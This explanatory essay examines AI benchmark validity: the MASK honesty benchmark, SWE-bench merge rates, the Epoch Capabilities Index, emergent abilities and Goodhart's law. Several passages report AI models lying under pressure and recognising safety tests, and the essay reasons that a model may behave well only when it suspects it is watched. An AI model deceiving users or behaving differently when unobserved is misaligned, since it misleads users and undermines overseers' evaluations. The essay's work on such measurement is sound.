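Theodore Kalaitzidis wants designers to apply a test like this before they build a benchmark. His procedure in *The Evaluation Trap* has four steps:

1. State the capability that the developers claim.
2. Work out which theory of that capability the claim relies on.
3. Derive what the system and its surroundings must be like if the theory is right.
4. Check whether the proposed benchmark can tell a system with the required mechanism from one that gets the same score in another way.

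A benchmark fails the last step if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if the benchmark cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

Kalaitzidis tries the procedure on a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn from the world without human-run training. The proposal appeals to cybernetics, a tradition in which a learner corrects its errors in real time as its surroundings respond to what it does. But one of its tests counts the trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and another counts the hours of exposure it needs to acquire language as a child does. A system could do well on the first test because of its earlier training. Kalaitzidis proposes interrupting the feedback during the test to see whether the learning suffers, the same kind of experiment as hiding the questioner from Hans.

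The third step is the most open to dispute. Kalaitzidis holds that some systems whose weights stay fixed after training cannot learn from feedback in real time. But an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and repairs the program corrects itself through its surroundings, even though its weights never change. Whether this counts as learning depends on the theory in the second step. Kalaitzidis treats such disagreements as useful findings, and he accepts that the procedure only suggests criteria, which researchers still have to test.

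Taken literally, his rule would reject most useful tests. A good pregnancy test can occasionally give a positive result for a woman who isn't pregnant, and doctors use it anyway. How often systems without the mechanism pass matters more than whether any can. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on one benchmark of airline bookings, probably because some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid. If another agent passes 60% of the tasks, it may have passed as few as 22 or as many as 60 of the 62 in every hundred that do require action, or 35% to 97% of them. The benchmark would be much more informative if its designers reported results on those 62 tasks separately.

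### Block's machine

Kalaitzidis assumes that the mechanism matters, not only the behavior. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass for a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

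A behaviorist can answer that no such machine could exist. If the judge speaks once a minute for an hour and chooses from 1,000 remarks each time, the list has to cover 1,000⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, sequences of remarks, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block could reply that he is arguing about what "intelligent" means, so the machine only has to be conceivable. But evaluators deal with systems that exist. Any real system that handles that many conversations must be working out at least some of its replies, so good behavior over a wide enough range is strong evidence about the mechanism. A bolder behaviorist would say that the imaginary machine is intelligent, and that people resist saying so only because they have fixed ideas about what thinking looks like from the inside.

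The behaviorist's answer works only if the range of questions is wide. A list of answers to a benchmark's 500 fixed questions would fit in a small file. Unless the evaluator writes new questions, a system could get a perfect score by the process Block described.

New questions also make the dispute less important in practice. A difference in mechanism that didn't affect behavior under any conditions wouldn't matter to a hospital choosing a model to read X-rays. Kalaitzidis more or less concedes this, since his own test of his framework compares predictions about behavior. He says people should reject the framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in truly new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed his way.

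### Telling lies from mistakes

Honesty depends on what a model believes as well as what it says, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy, the correctness of a model's beliefs. To separate the two, they ask a model about a fact in a neutral setting and treat the answer as its belief. They also give the model a reason to lie, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. The model is honest if its statement under pressure agrees with its belief, and accurate if its belief agrees with the facts.

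Suppose that a company really did recall one of its products.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recalled the product. | It recalled the product. | Yes | Yes |
| It recalled the product. | It did not. | Yes | No |
| It did not. | It did not. | No | Yes |
| It did not. | It recalled the product. | No | No |

A benchmark that only checks the answer under pressure against the facts would pass the first and last rows, although the model in the last row tried to lie and told the truth by accident. For questions with two possible answers, if a model is accurate with probability *a* and independently honest with probability *h*, it makes a true statement with probability

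*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

The formula gives the same result if *a* and *h* are swapped. A model that is 90% accurate and 80% honest makes true statements 74% of the time, and so does one that is 80% accurate and 90% honest. The first model lies twice as often as the second, but the score doesn't show this difference.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models of early 2025 did well on earlier tests of truthfulness, yet often lied under pressure. Those models are now old, so the result is weaker evidence about how honest current models are than it is that a model can be accurate without being honest.

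MASK's scores can also misrepresent a model's honesty. Suppose a model never lies but accidentally gives the wrong one of two answers 5% of the time in each setting. Its two answers will disagree in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases, and a simple comparison would count all of these as lies. Asking the neutral question several times helps with this. But a model that tells the same lie in both settings would still look honest, because the neutral answer is only a proxy for what the model believes.

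Some of the scenarios also raise a question about what counts as lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, describes six types of scenario among the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples. In one, the model has to say whether it will stand by a falsehood it told earlier, which clearly tests honesty. In another, someone asks the model to write disinformation. A model that complies may be helping to deceive other people, but it has not misled the person who asked. A low score on that type is evidence that the model is willing to do harm, which is also worth measuring, rather than that it tends to lie to users.

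### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. People often take a score of 60% to mean that the model can solve 60% of such problems in real projects.

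SWE-bench uses tests to score a patch, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed patches by five models for 95 of the problems, without knowing which patches came from AI. They reviewed all 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their patches for only about 21%.

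Part of that gap comes from the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the average gap to 24 percentage points.

The correction assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as they turn down these human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Let *t* be the share of test-passing patches that deserve merging, and *f* the chance that a maintainer accepts one that does not. The share that maintainers accept is then

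0.68*t* + *f*(1 − *t*).

The reviewers accepted about 37% of the patches that had passed the tests. If *f* is zero, *t* is about 55%, but if *f* is 10%, *t* is about 47%. There were also only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put *t* between 46% and 68% even if *f* is zero. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Its summary, that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not get merged, is about as precise as the data allow.

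The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not really fix the problem or broke other code, which are errors the tests should have caught. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. A model can improve on wordiness and conventions with little effect on its score. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and the improvement between them was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61, but METR judged its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

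METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. They had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study did not measure the 24-point gap for the much stronger models of late 2026. There is only weak evidence that merge rates were also rising more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 points a year for all five models, but it shrank to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best when released.

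The tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different fix that works. METR assumed that maintainers would turn down every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If that is right, a model that scores 90% has little room left to improve. Developers have also not all used the same problems. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that GPT-5 was scored on 477 of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though it expects such omissions to make almost no difference. The benchmark had already lost some of its standing by the time METR's study appeared. The Decoder wrote in *Half of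 AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that it "is (or was)" one of the most important in its field.

### Level on an index, apart at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Their output was graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. No model met the standard on any task.

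An October round of the same project had shown the opposite pattern, in which two models did the work equally well despite different index scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra 3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, each model met 65% of the items on the rubrics, which list the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work.

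One explanation is that a total can hide different strengths. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall index score than Fable 5.1 and a record mathematics score, but Fable 5.1 is ahead on software. An employer who needs no mathematics would notice only Fable's advantage. Chance may also play a part. The October round had 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning experiments, and each model attempted each task once without human help. If the tasks count equally, one task on which one model gets full marks and the other gets zero changes the gap by about 9 points.

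Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs behind the 65% score if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of the work that a model can take over. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then confused the proxy with the property, presenting these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's staff would presumably have wanted to catch this error regardless of the quality of the rest of the work.

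The claim that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, however much of the work models have taken over.

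Benchmarks that sample different work can rank different models first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they thought it bad at software engineering. They picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most, whereas Epoch picked jobs its own staff do. Both results can be right, so a claim that one of these models is better at "real work" is incomplete unless it specifies the work.

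### When a model suspects a test

Models often recognize safety tests. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could therefore get nearly the same score as one that always behaves well.

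Let *b*₁ be the rate of bad behavior when a model suspects a test, and *b*₀ the rate when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, the overall rate is

*s* *b*₁ + (1 − *s*)*b*₀.

When a model suspects a test in 96% of runs (*s* = 0.96), the result depends almost entirely on *b*₁, the rate of bad behavior in those runs. Suppose an evaluator sees no bad behavior in 1,000 runs. If all the runs were alike, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. But only 40 of the runs are evidence about *b*₀, the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. With 40 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that *b*₀ is below about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, and the 40 runs may have been the ones with the least temptation to misbehave.

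A model's behavior in ordinary use then depends on how often it suspects it is being tested. If it rarely does, *b*₀ is the rate that matters, and the test has measured that rate badly. If it also suspects a test during much of its real work, the test predicts its behavior better, but users' safety depends on the model continuing to mistake real work for a test.

A model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, so suspicion does not prove that it behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators can test this by making the scenarios more realistic. If suspicion falls from 96% of runs to 30% and the model behaves just as well, its good results deserve more trust. Bad behavior is usually more informative than good. If a model misbehaves even when it thinks someone is watching, there is little reason to expect better when it thinks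 nobody is, unless it took the scenario for a game with nothing at stake.

### When the standard is a proxy too

Showing that a score has diverged from a property requires another way to judge the property. Psychologists call this other standard the criterion. It may also need checking, which is known as the *criterion problem*. For example, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

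The problem is harder when the only available standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored models by how often they agreed with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on that many pairs, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

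A perfect judge would not get 100% on such a test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that 77% is how often two equally good experts agree when they make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*e*² + (1 − *e*)² = 0.77,

and *e* is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would match one expert's choices only 87% of the time, and the test would count the other 13% against it.

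Experts probably make correlated mistakes, since they read the same papers and may all overrate the same fashionable kind of proposal. They would then agree more often than they were right, and a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them. Adding more experts of the same kind would not reveal the bias. *Measurement Without Validity* makes a similar point about panels that grade agents on unrealistic conversations, where agreement among the graders does not make up for the distorted signal they are grading.

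A low score on TASTE supports the claim that a model chooses differently from the experts. A score reliably below 50% would be evidence that the model was applying some consistent standard, because guessing would not produce it. To conclude that the model's judgment is poor, an evaluator also needs evidence that the experts choose well. Researchers could test this by carrying out both proposals from some of the pairs and seeing which worked better, but this might take months, and they would first have to agree on how to measure the success of safety research.

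## What arithmetic a score supports

A score that always rises and falls with its target property can still mislead people about how much the property has changed. As *Measurement in Science* points out, something at 60°C is not twice as hot as something at 30°C, because the Celsius scale puts its zero at an arbitrary point. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Treating the ratio of the Celsius numbers as a ratio of how hot the two things are is proxy confusion.

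### Scale types and the meaningfulness test

In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far people can change the numbers without losing information. The simplest type, a nominal scale, only sorts things into classes, such as "refused" and "complied". The other three are these:

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Kind of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | A is harder than B |
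| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius | This rise is twice that rise |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Kilograms, hours | A is twice as heavy as B |

The classification leads to a *meaningfulness test*, under which a numerical statement is about the property only if it stays true under every rescaling the scale permits. "The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 30°C to 40°C" passes, because in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. "60°C is twice as hot as 30°C" fails, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees.

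To apply the test, an evaluator has to know the score's scale type, which depends on the property being measured. A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the share of items a model gets right, since 80% is twice as many right answers as 40%. An evaluator needs separate evidence to show that the same score is more than an ordinal scale for ability.

### How relabeling can change the winner

Graders often rate answers as poor, fair, good or excellent, number the grades from 1 to 4 and take an average. Nothing guarantees that the steps between grades are equal. Here are two imaginary models with three answers each:

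| Model | Grades | Average with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average with 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good, good, good | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | Fair, fair, excellent | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Both numberings keep the grades in order, so if the scale is ordinal, the claim "A is better on average" fails the test. The claim "A's median answer is better" passes, because A's middle answer is good and B's is fair under any numbering that keeps the order.

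Many comparisons depend less on the numbers chosen for the grades than this one does. If two models give the same number of answers, and A has at least as many as B at or above every grade, B can't come out ahead under any numbering that keeps the grades in order. In the table, A has more answers that are at least good, but B has more that are excellent, so the winner depends on the number assigned to "excellent". Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, says that averages of ordinal data usually give sensible results in large samples, partly because people mostly use them to conclude that one thing is higher than another.

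### "Twice as capable" and the last few points

If one model solves 40 of 100 problems and another solves 80, calling the second "twice as capable" would be meaningful only if a score of zero meant no ability at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The ratio also depends on the choice of problems. Adding 100 easy problems that both models can solve changes the scores to 70% and 90%, so the second score is only about 1.3 times the first.

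Differences in percentage points can also mislead near a benchmark's ceiling. The rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both five points, but the first removes a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes half. In log odds, the unit used in item response theory, the second rise is 3.7 times as large as the first. These comparisons correctly describe changes in right answers, errors and odds, but none of them necessarily measures the change in ability.

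### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids these ceilings by putting many benchmarks on one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and Epoch estimates the values in much the same way. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable numbers, because other models link the benchmarks they took.

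The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty but very different slopes. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

Benchmark scores don't determine the index's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every *C* and *D* leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had anchored their scale to a benchmark instead. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97, a difference of 35%. On the current index, GPT-5's score is 15% higher. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, and Epoch warns that absolute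 values on the index mean nothing by themselves.

#### Are the points equal?

Epoch says that the scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, but the equal steps come from the choice of curve. Besides the logistic curve, Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. With the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%, while with the logistic curve it takes twice as much. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, so the data do not settle whether the two gains are equal.

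Lewis thinks any curve that is roughly straight in the middle would probably work. If so, the choice of curve should not change the broad trend much. It matters more that the method gives all the benchmarks a curve of the same basic shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would at best determine the order of the models.

Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier advance. They suggest that the data on older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later advance less striking. Lewis explains the gaps as artifacts of the statistical assumptions. People's impressions are also unreliable, so the disagreement does not show that the index is wrong, but there is little else to check the gaps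 against.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship holds and models gain 5 points every six months, the index rises linearly while the same models' time horizon grows exponentially.

Claims of acceleration need at least an interval scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024. Changing the scale's zero or unit can't remove that acceleration, but a rescaling that preserves only the order of the scores can. Lewis suspects that new benchmarks exaggerated the acceleration by testing the multi-step reasoning that newer models were good at, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The method used to detect the acceleration also found one in 38% of simulated histories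 that had none.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and large models have, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

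Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the metric. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with probability *p*. It then completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Expected errors in ten steps | Chance of no errors |
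|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.9 to 0.99 is about the same size of increase as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, but it adds more than twice as much to the chance of success. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 such tasks, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

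Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to do longer sums appeared suddenly as models grew. When they counted how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces) were wrong in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. More test problems showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, even though BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways.

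The researchers also produced "emergence" on purpose. They trained image-compressing networks of increasing size, and the error in the reconstructed pictures fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

#### When only complete success counts

Defenders of emergence can reply that the all-or-nothing outcome is often what matters. A bank transfer fails, for example, if one digit of the account number is wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the question is partly what counts as mastering a task, not just the metric's mathematical form. If the target property is the ability to produce fully correct sums, the jump is real, and an evaluator who reports only the smoothly changing count of wrong tokens is using a worse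 proxy. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and do not claim that models cannot have emergent abilities.

This reply defends the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but not the claim that they are unpredictable. Someone who knows that accuracy per step has risen from 0.8 to 0.9 can predict a large gain in complete successes, though only roughly, because real errors are not independent. The prediction is the useful part for safety, because an evaluator who records only whether a model completes a ten-step cyberattack will see very little progress until late. Scoring the steps as well gives some warning.

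The meaningfulness test also limits what either side can conclude. If evaluators can only rank models by capability, the shape of a curve does not show whether capability rose suddenly or gradually. The count of wrong tokens is just another metric and does not measure the ability directly. A change inside the model that explains the jump would be better evidence.

#### Where the dispute stands

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

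The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence, which is roughly the total rise in scores divided by the typical rise from one model to the next. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

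Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the usual graphs, which show one training run for each model size, can make a mostly gradual rise in the chance of success look like a sudden jump. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing the random starting point, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. A graph with one run per size jumps when it shows a failing run at one size and a successful run at the next. Across all the runs, the chance of success mostly rose gradually with size, after a minimum size below which every run failed. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error.

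Zhao and colleagues also randomly reset part of each of 80 copies of a small Qwen language model, retrained them, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One cluster of models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. So a jump in multiple-choice scores can be real, and persist under a continuous metric, yet mostly reflect learning the answer format rather than the subject.

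Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the model. They studied ten training runs for each of five small language models on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, learned a pattern the task required. Copying those patterns into the version saved just before the jump produced most of the improvement. This is better evidence of a real change than the shape of any curve, although it comes from tiny models and concerns jumps during training rather than between model sizes.

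*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if researchers can find a mechanism.

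### Why amounts need a tighter link than order

To claim that one model is better at mathematics than another, an evaluator needs a score that tends to rise with mathematical ability, and a difference too large to be noise. To claim that it is better by a certain amount, the evaluator also needs to know how much ability a given increase in score represents. For example, if three models score 40%, 60% and 70%, the first gap in score is twice the second. But if ability is proportional to the number of right answers per wrong answer, the values are 0.67, 1.5 and 2.33, and the two gaps are equal. The models rank in the same order either way. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not show which scale matches ability.

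The same problem arises between answering test questions and having the broader ability people care about. Lewis points out that a sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 meters in about five seconds, but it is much less clear what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would be like. Running speed is close to what people mean by being a good sprinter, while no single measurement is that close to what they mean by being good at football.

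Ranking alone is enough to compare some gaps. GPT-5 is further ahead of GPT-2 than of GPT-4 on any scale that ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above GPT-2, because the larger gap contains the smaller one. People can also compare some gaps that do not overlap. In Lewis's example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Such judgments work for large differences but are too rough to show whether AI progress sped up by 20% last year.

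### Tying the scale to hours or money

An evaluator can get a ratio scale by measuring an outcome that already has one. Hours and money both have a true zero, so "this model can do tasks that take people twice as long" and "this model saves us twice as much money" both pass the meaningfulness test. If a company wants to know how much money a model will save, money is the target property and needs no further conversion.

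The difficulty returns when someone treats the hours or the money as an amount of capability. Lewis observes that a quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all of history before them. For hours, this follows from exponential growth. For capability, it would mean that the last few versions of a model were a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to those versions. Someone could accept that conclusion, but the measurement in hours does not establish it.

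Outcomes also depend on the setting. In another of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. If employers can detect a difference of 1%, Alice will get nearly every job they both apply for. If employers notice only differences of about 50%, the two will do about equally well. Alice's success can therefore change a lot while her productivity stays the same. Similarly, a slightly better AI model might win most of a market because customers can easily switch.

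### Is capability a quantity at all?

All of this assumes that a model has some true amount of capability. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists build the same assumption about mental attributes into their statistical models without first testing it. On his account, as *Measurement in Science* describes it, measuring means estimating ratios between quantities that exist whether or not anyone measures them. One rod can be three times as long as another, for example, before anyone measures either. If capability has no such ratios, evaluators can still report how often a model succeeds and how long its tasks take people, but there is no correct answer to how many times more capable one model is than another.

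The physicist Norman Campbell raised an earlier version of the problem. People can add two lengths by laying rods end to end, but they cannot add two sensations of loudness this way. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that an interval scale can be built without physical addition. Their method, *conjoint measurement*, uses the way two attributes trade off against each other.

Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of easy tasks, and a stronger model B solves 60% of a set of medium ones. The improvement from A to B exactly offsets the increase in difficulty from easy to medium. If B solves 80% of the easy tasks and a still stronger model C solves 80% of the medium ones, the improvement from B to C offsets the same increase, so the two improvements are equal. This reasoning depends only on which scores match, so it doesn't assume a particular curve relating scores to capability.

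Conjoint measurement can also show that an attribute lacks the required structure. An attribute has that structure only if the two improvements are also equal for other pairs of task sets and the models rank in the same order on every set. General capability seems to fail the second condition, since GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software. A narrower ability, such as adding long numbers, is more likely to meet both conditions.

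Lewis also discusses a puzzle that Michell raised about item response theory. If a test had no noise, every model above a question's threshold would pass it and every model below would fail. The results would put the models in order, but they would not show how far apart the thresholds are. The theory infers those distances from inconsistency in the answers, so it could not infer them from a perfectly consistent test. It would be strange if a real quantity became harder to measure as the instrument improved.

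A 70% chance of success may be a fact about the model rather than noise in the test, as Voudouris and colleagues' account of capability implies. That holds only if the model causes the inconsistent results. If they come from ambiguous questions or careless grading, the intervals partly measure the faults of the test.

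## Metrics that become targets

The scale of a score determines what arithmetic it supports, but only while the link between the score and the property it measures stays the same. Developers gain money and attention from high scores, and training can reward a model for them directly. Efforts to raise a score can weaken its link to the property, even if evaluators chose the metric carefully.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

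In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for dead rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the officials switched to paying one cent per tail because the corpses were piling up. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents bred rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

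People often confuse three possible faults in a scheme like this. First, the metric may never have been valid. Counting the rats seen at noon would have been a poor guide from the start, because rats mostly come out at night. Second, a reasonable metric may stop working when people try to raise it. A tail was decent evidence of a dead rat until tails were worth money. Third, people may come to treat the metric as the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. An official who thought the scheme was going well just because the tails kept coming would have made this mistake.

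Only surrogation requires someone to confuse the measure with what it is meant to measure. The rat breeders knew that tails were not pest control, and an official who knew this too could still have ended up with a worthless count. An evaluator can also knowingly use an invalid benchmark because there is no better one.

The remedies also differ. A metric that was never valid needs a new design even if nobody is trying to raise it, while one distorted by pressure to raise it may work again when the pressure stops. Surrogation can persist even when the metric is good, because people are mistaking the metric for what it measures.

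### What pressure does to a high score

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose that a score is the sum of the property and an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Among systems with a score of *s*, the average value of the property is

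*s* × (variance of property) / (variance of property + variance of error).

An evaluator who selects a system with a score of 3 should therefore expect the property's value to be 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. Suppose some developers then start training their models on similar questions while others do not, and this raises the variance of the error to 4. The evaluator should now expect a system with a score of 3 to have a value of only 3 × 1/5, or 0.6.

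Any imperfect test produces the gap between 3 and 1.5, with or without pressure on the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this irreducible error is not what Goodhart's law is about. The fall from 1.5 to 0.6 illustrates the law better because it happens only when people try to improve the score.

Goodhart's law can harm even evaluators who aren't confused. If they know the new variance, they can use the formula to avoid overrating the system, but they still lose information. Among systems with the same score, the variance of the property rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it would be 1 with no test.

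In this example, a higher score always suggests more of the property, but that can change if very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimization depends on how likely extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the metric is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

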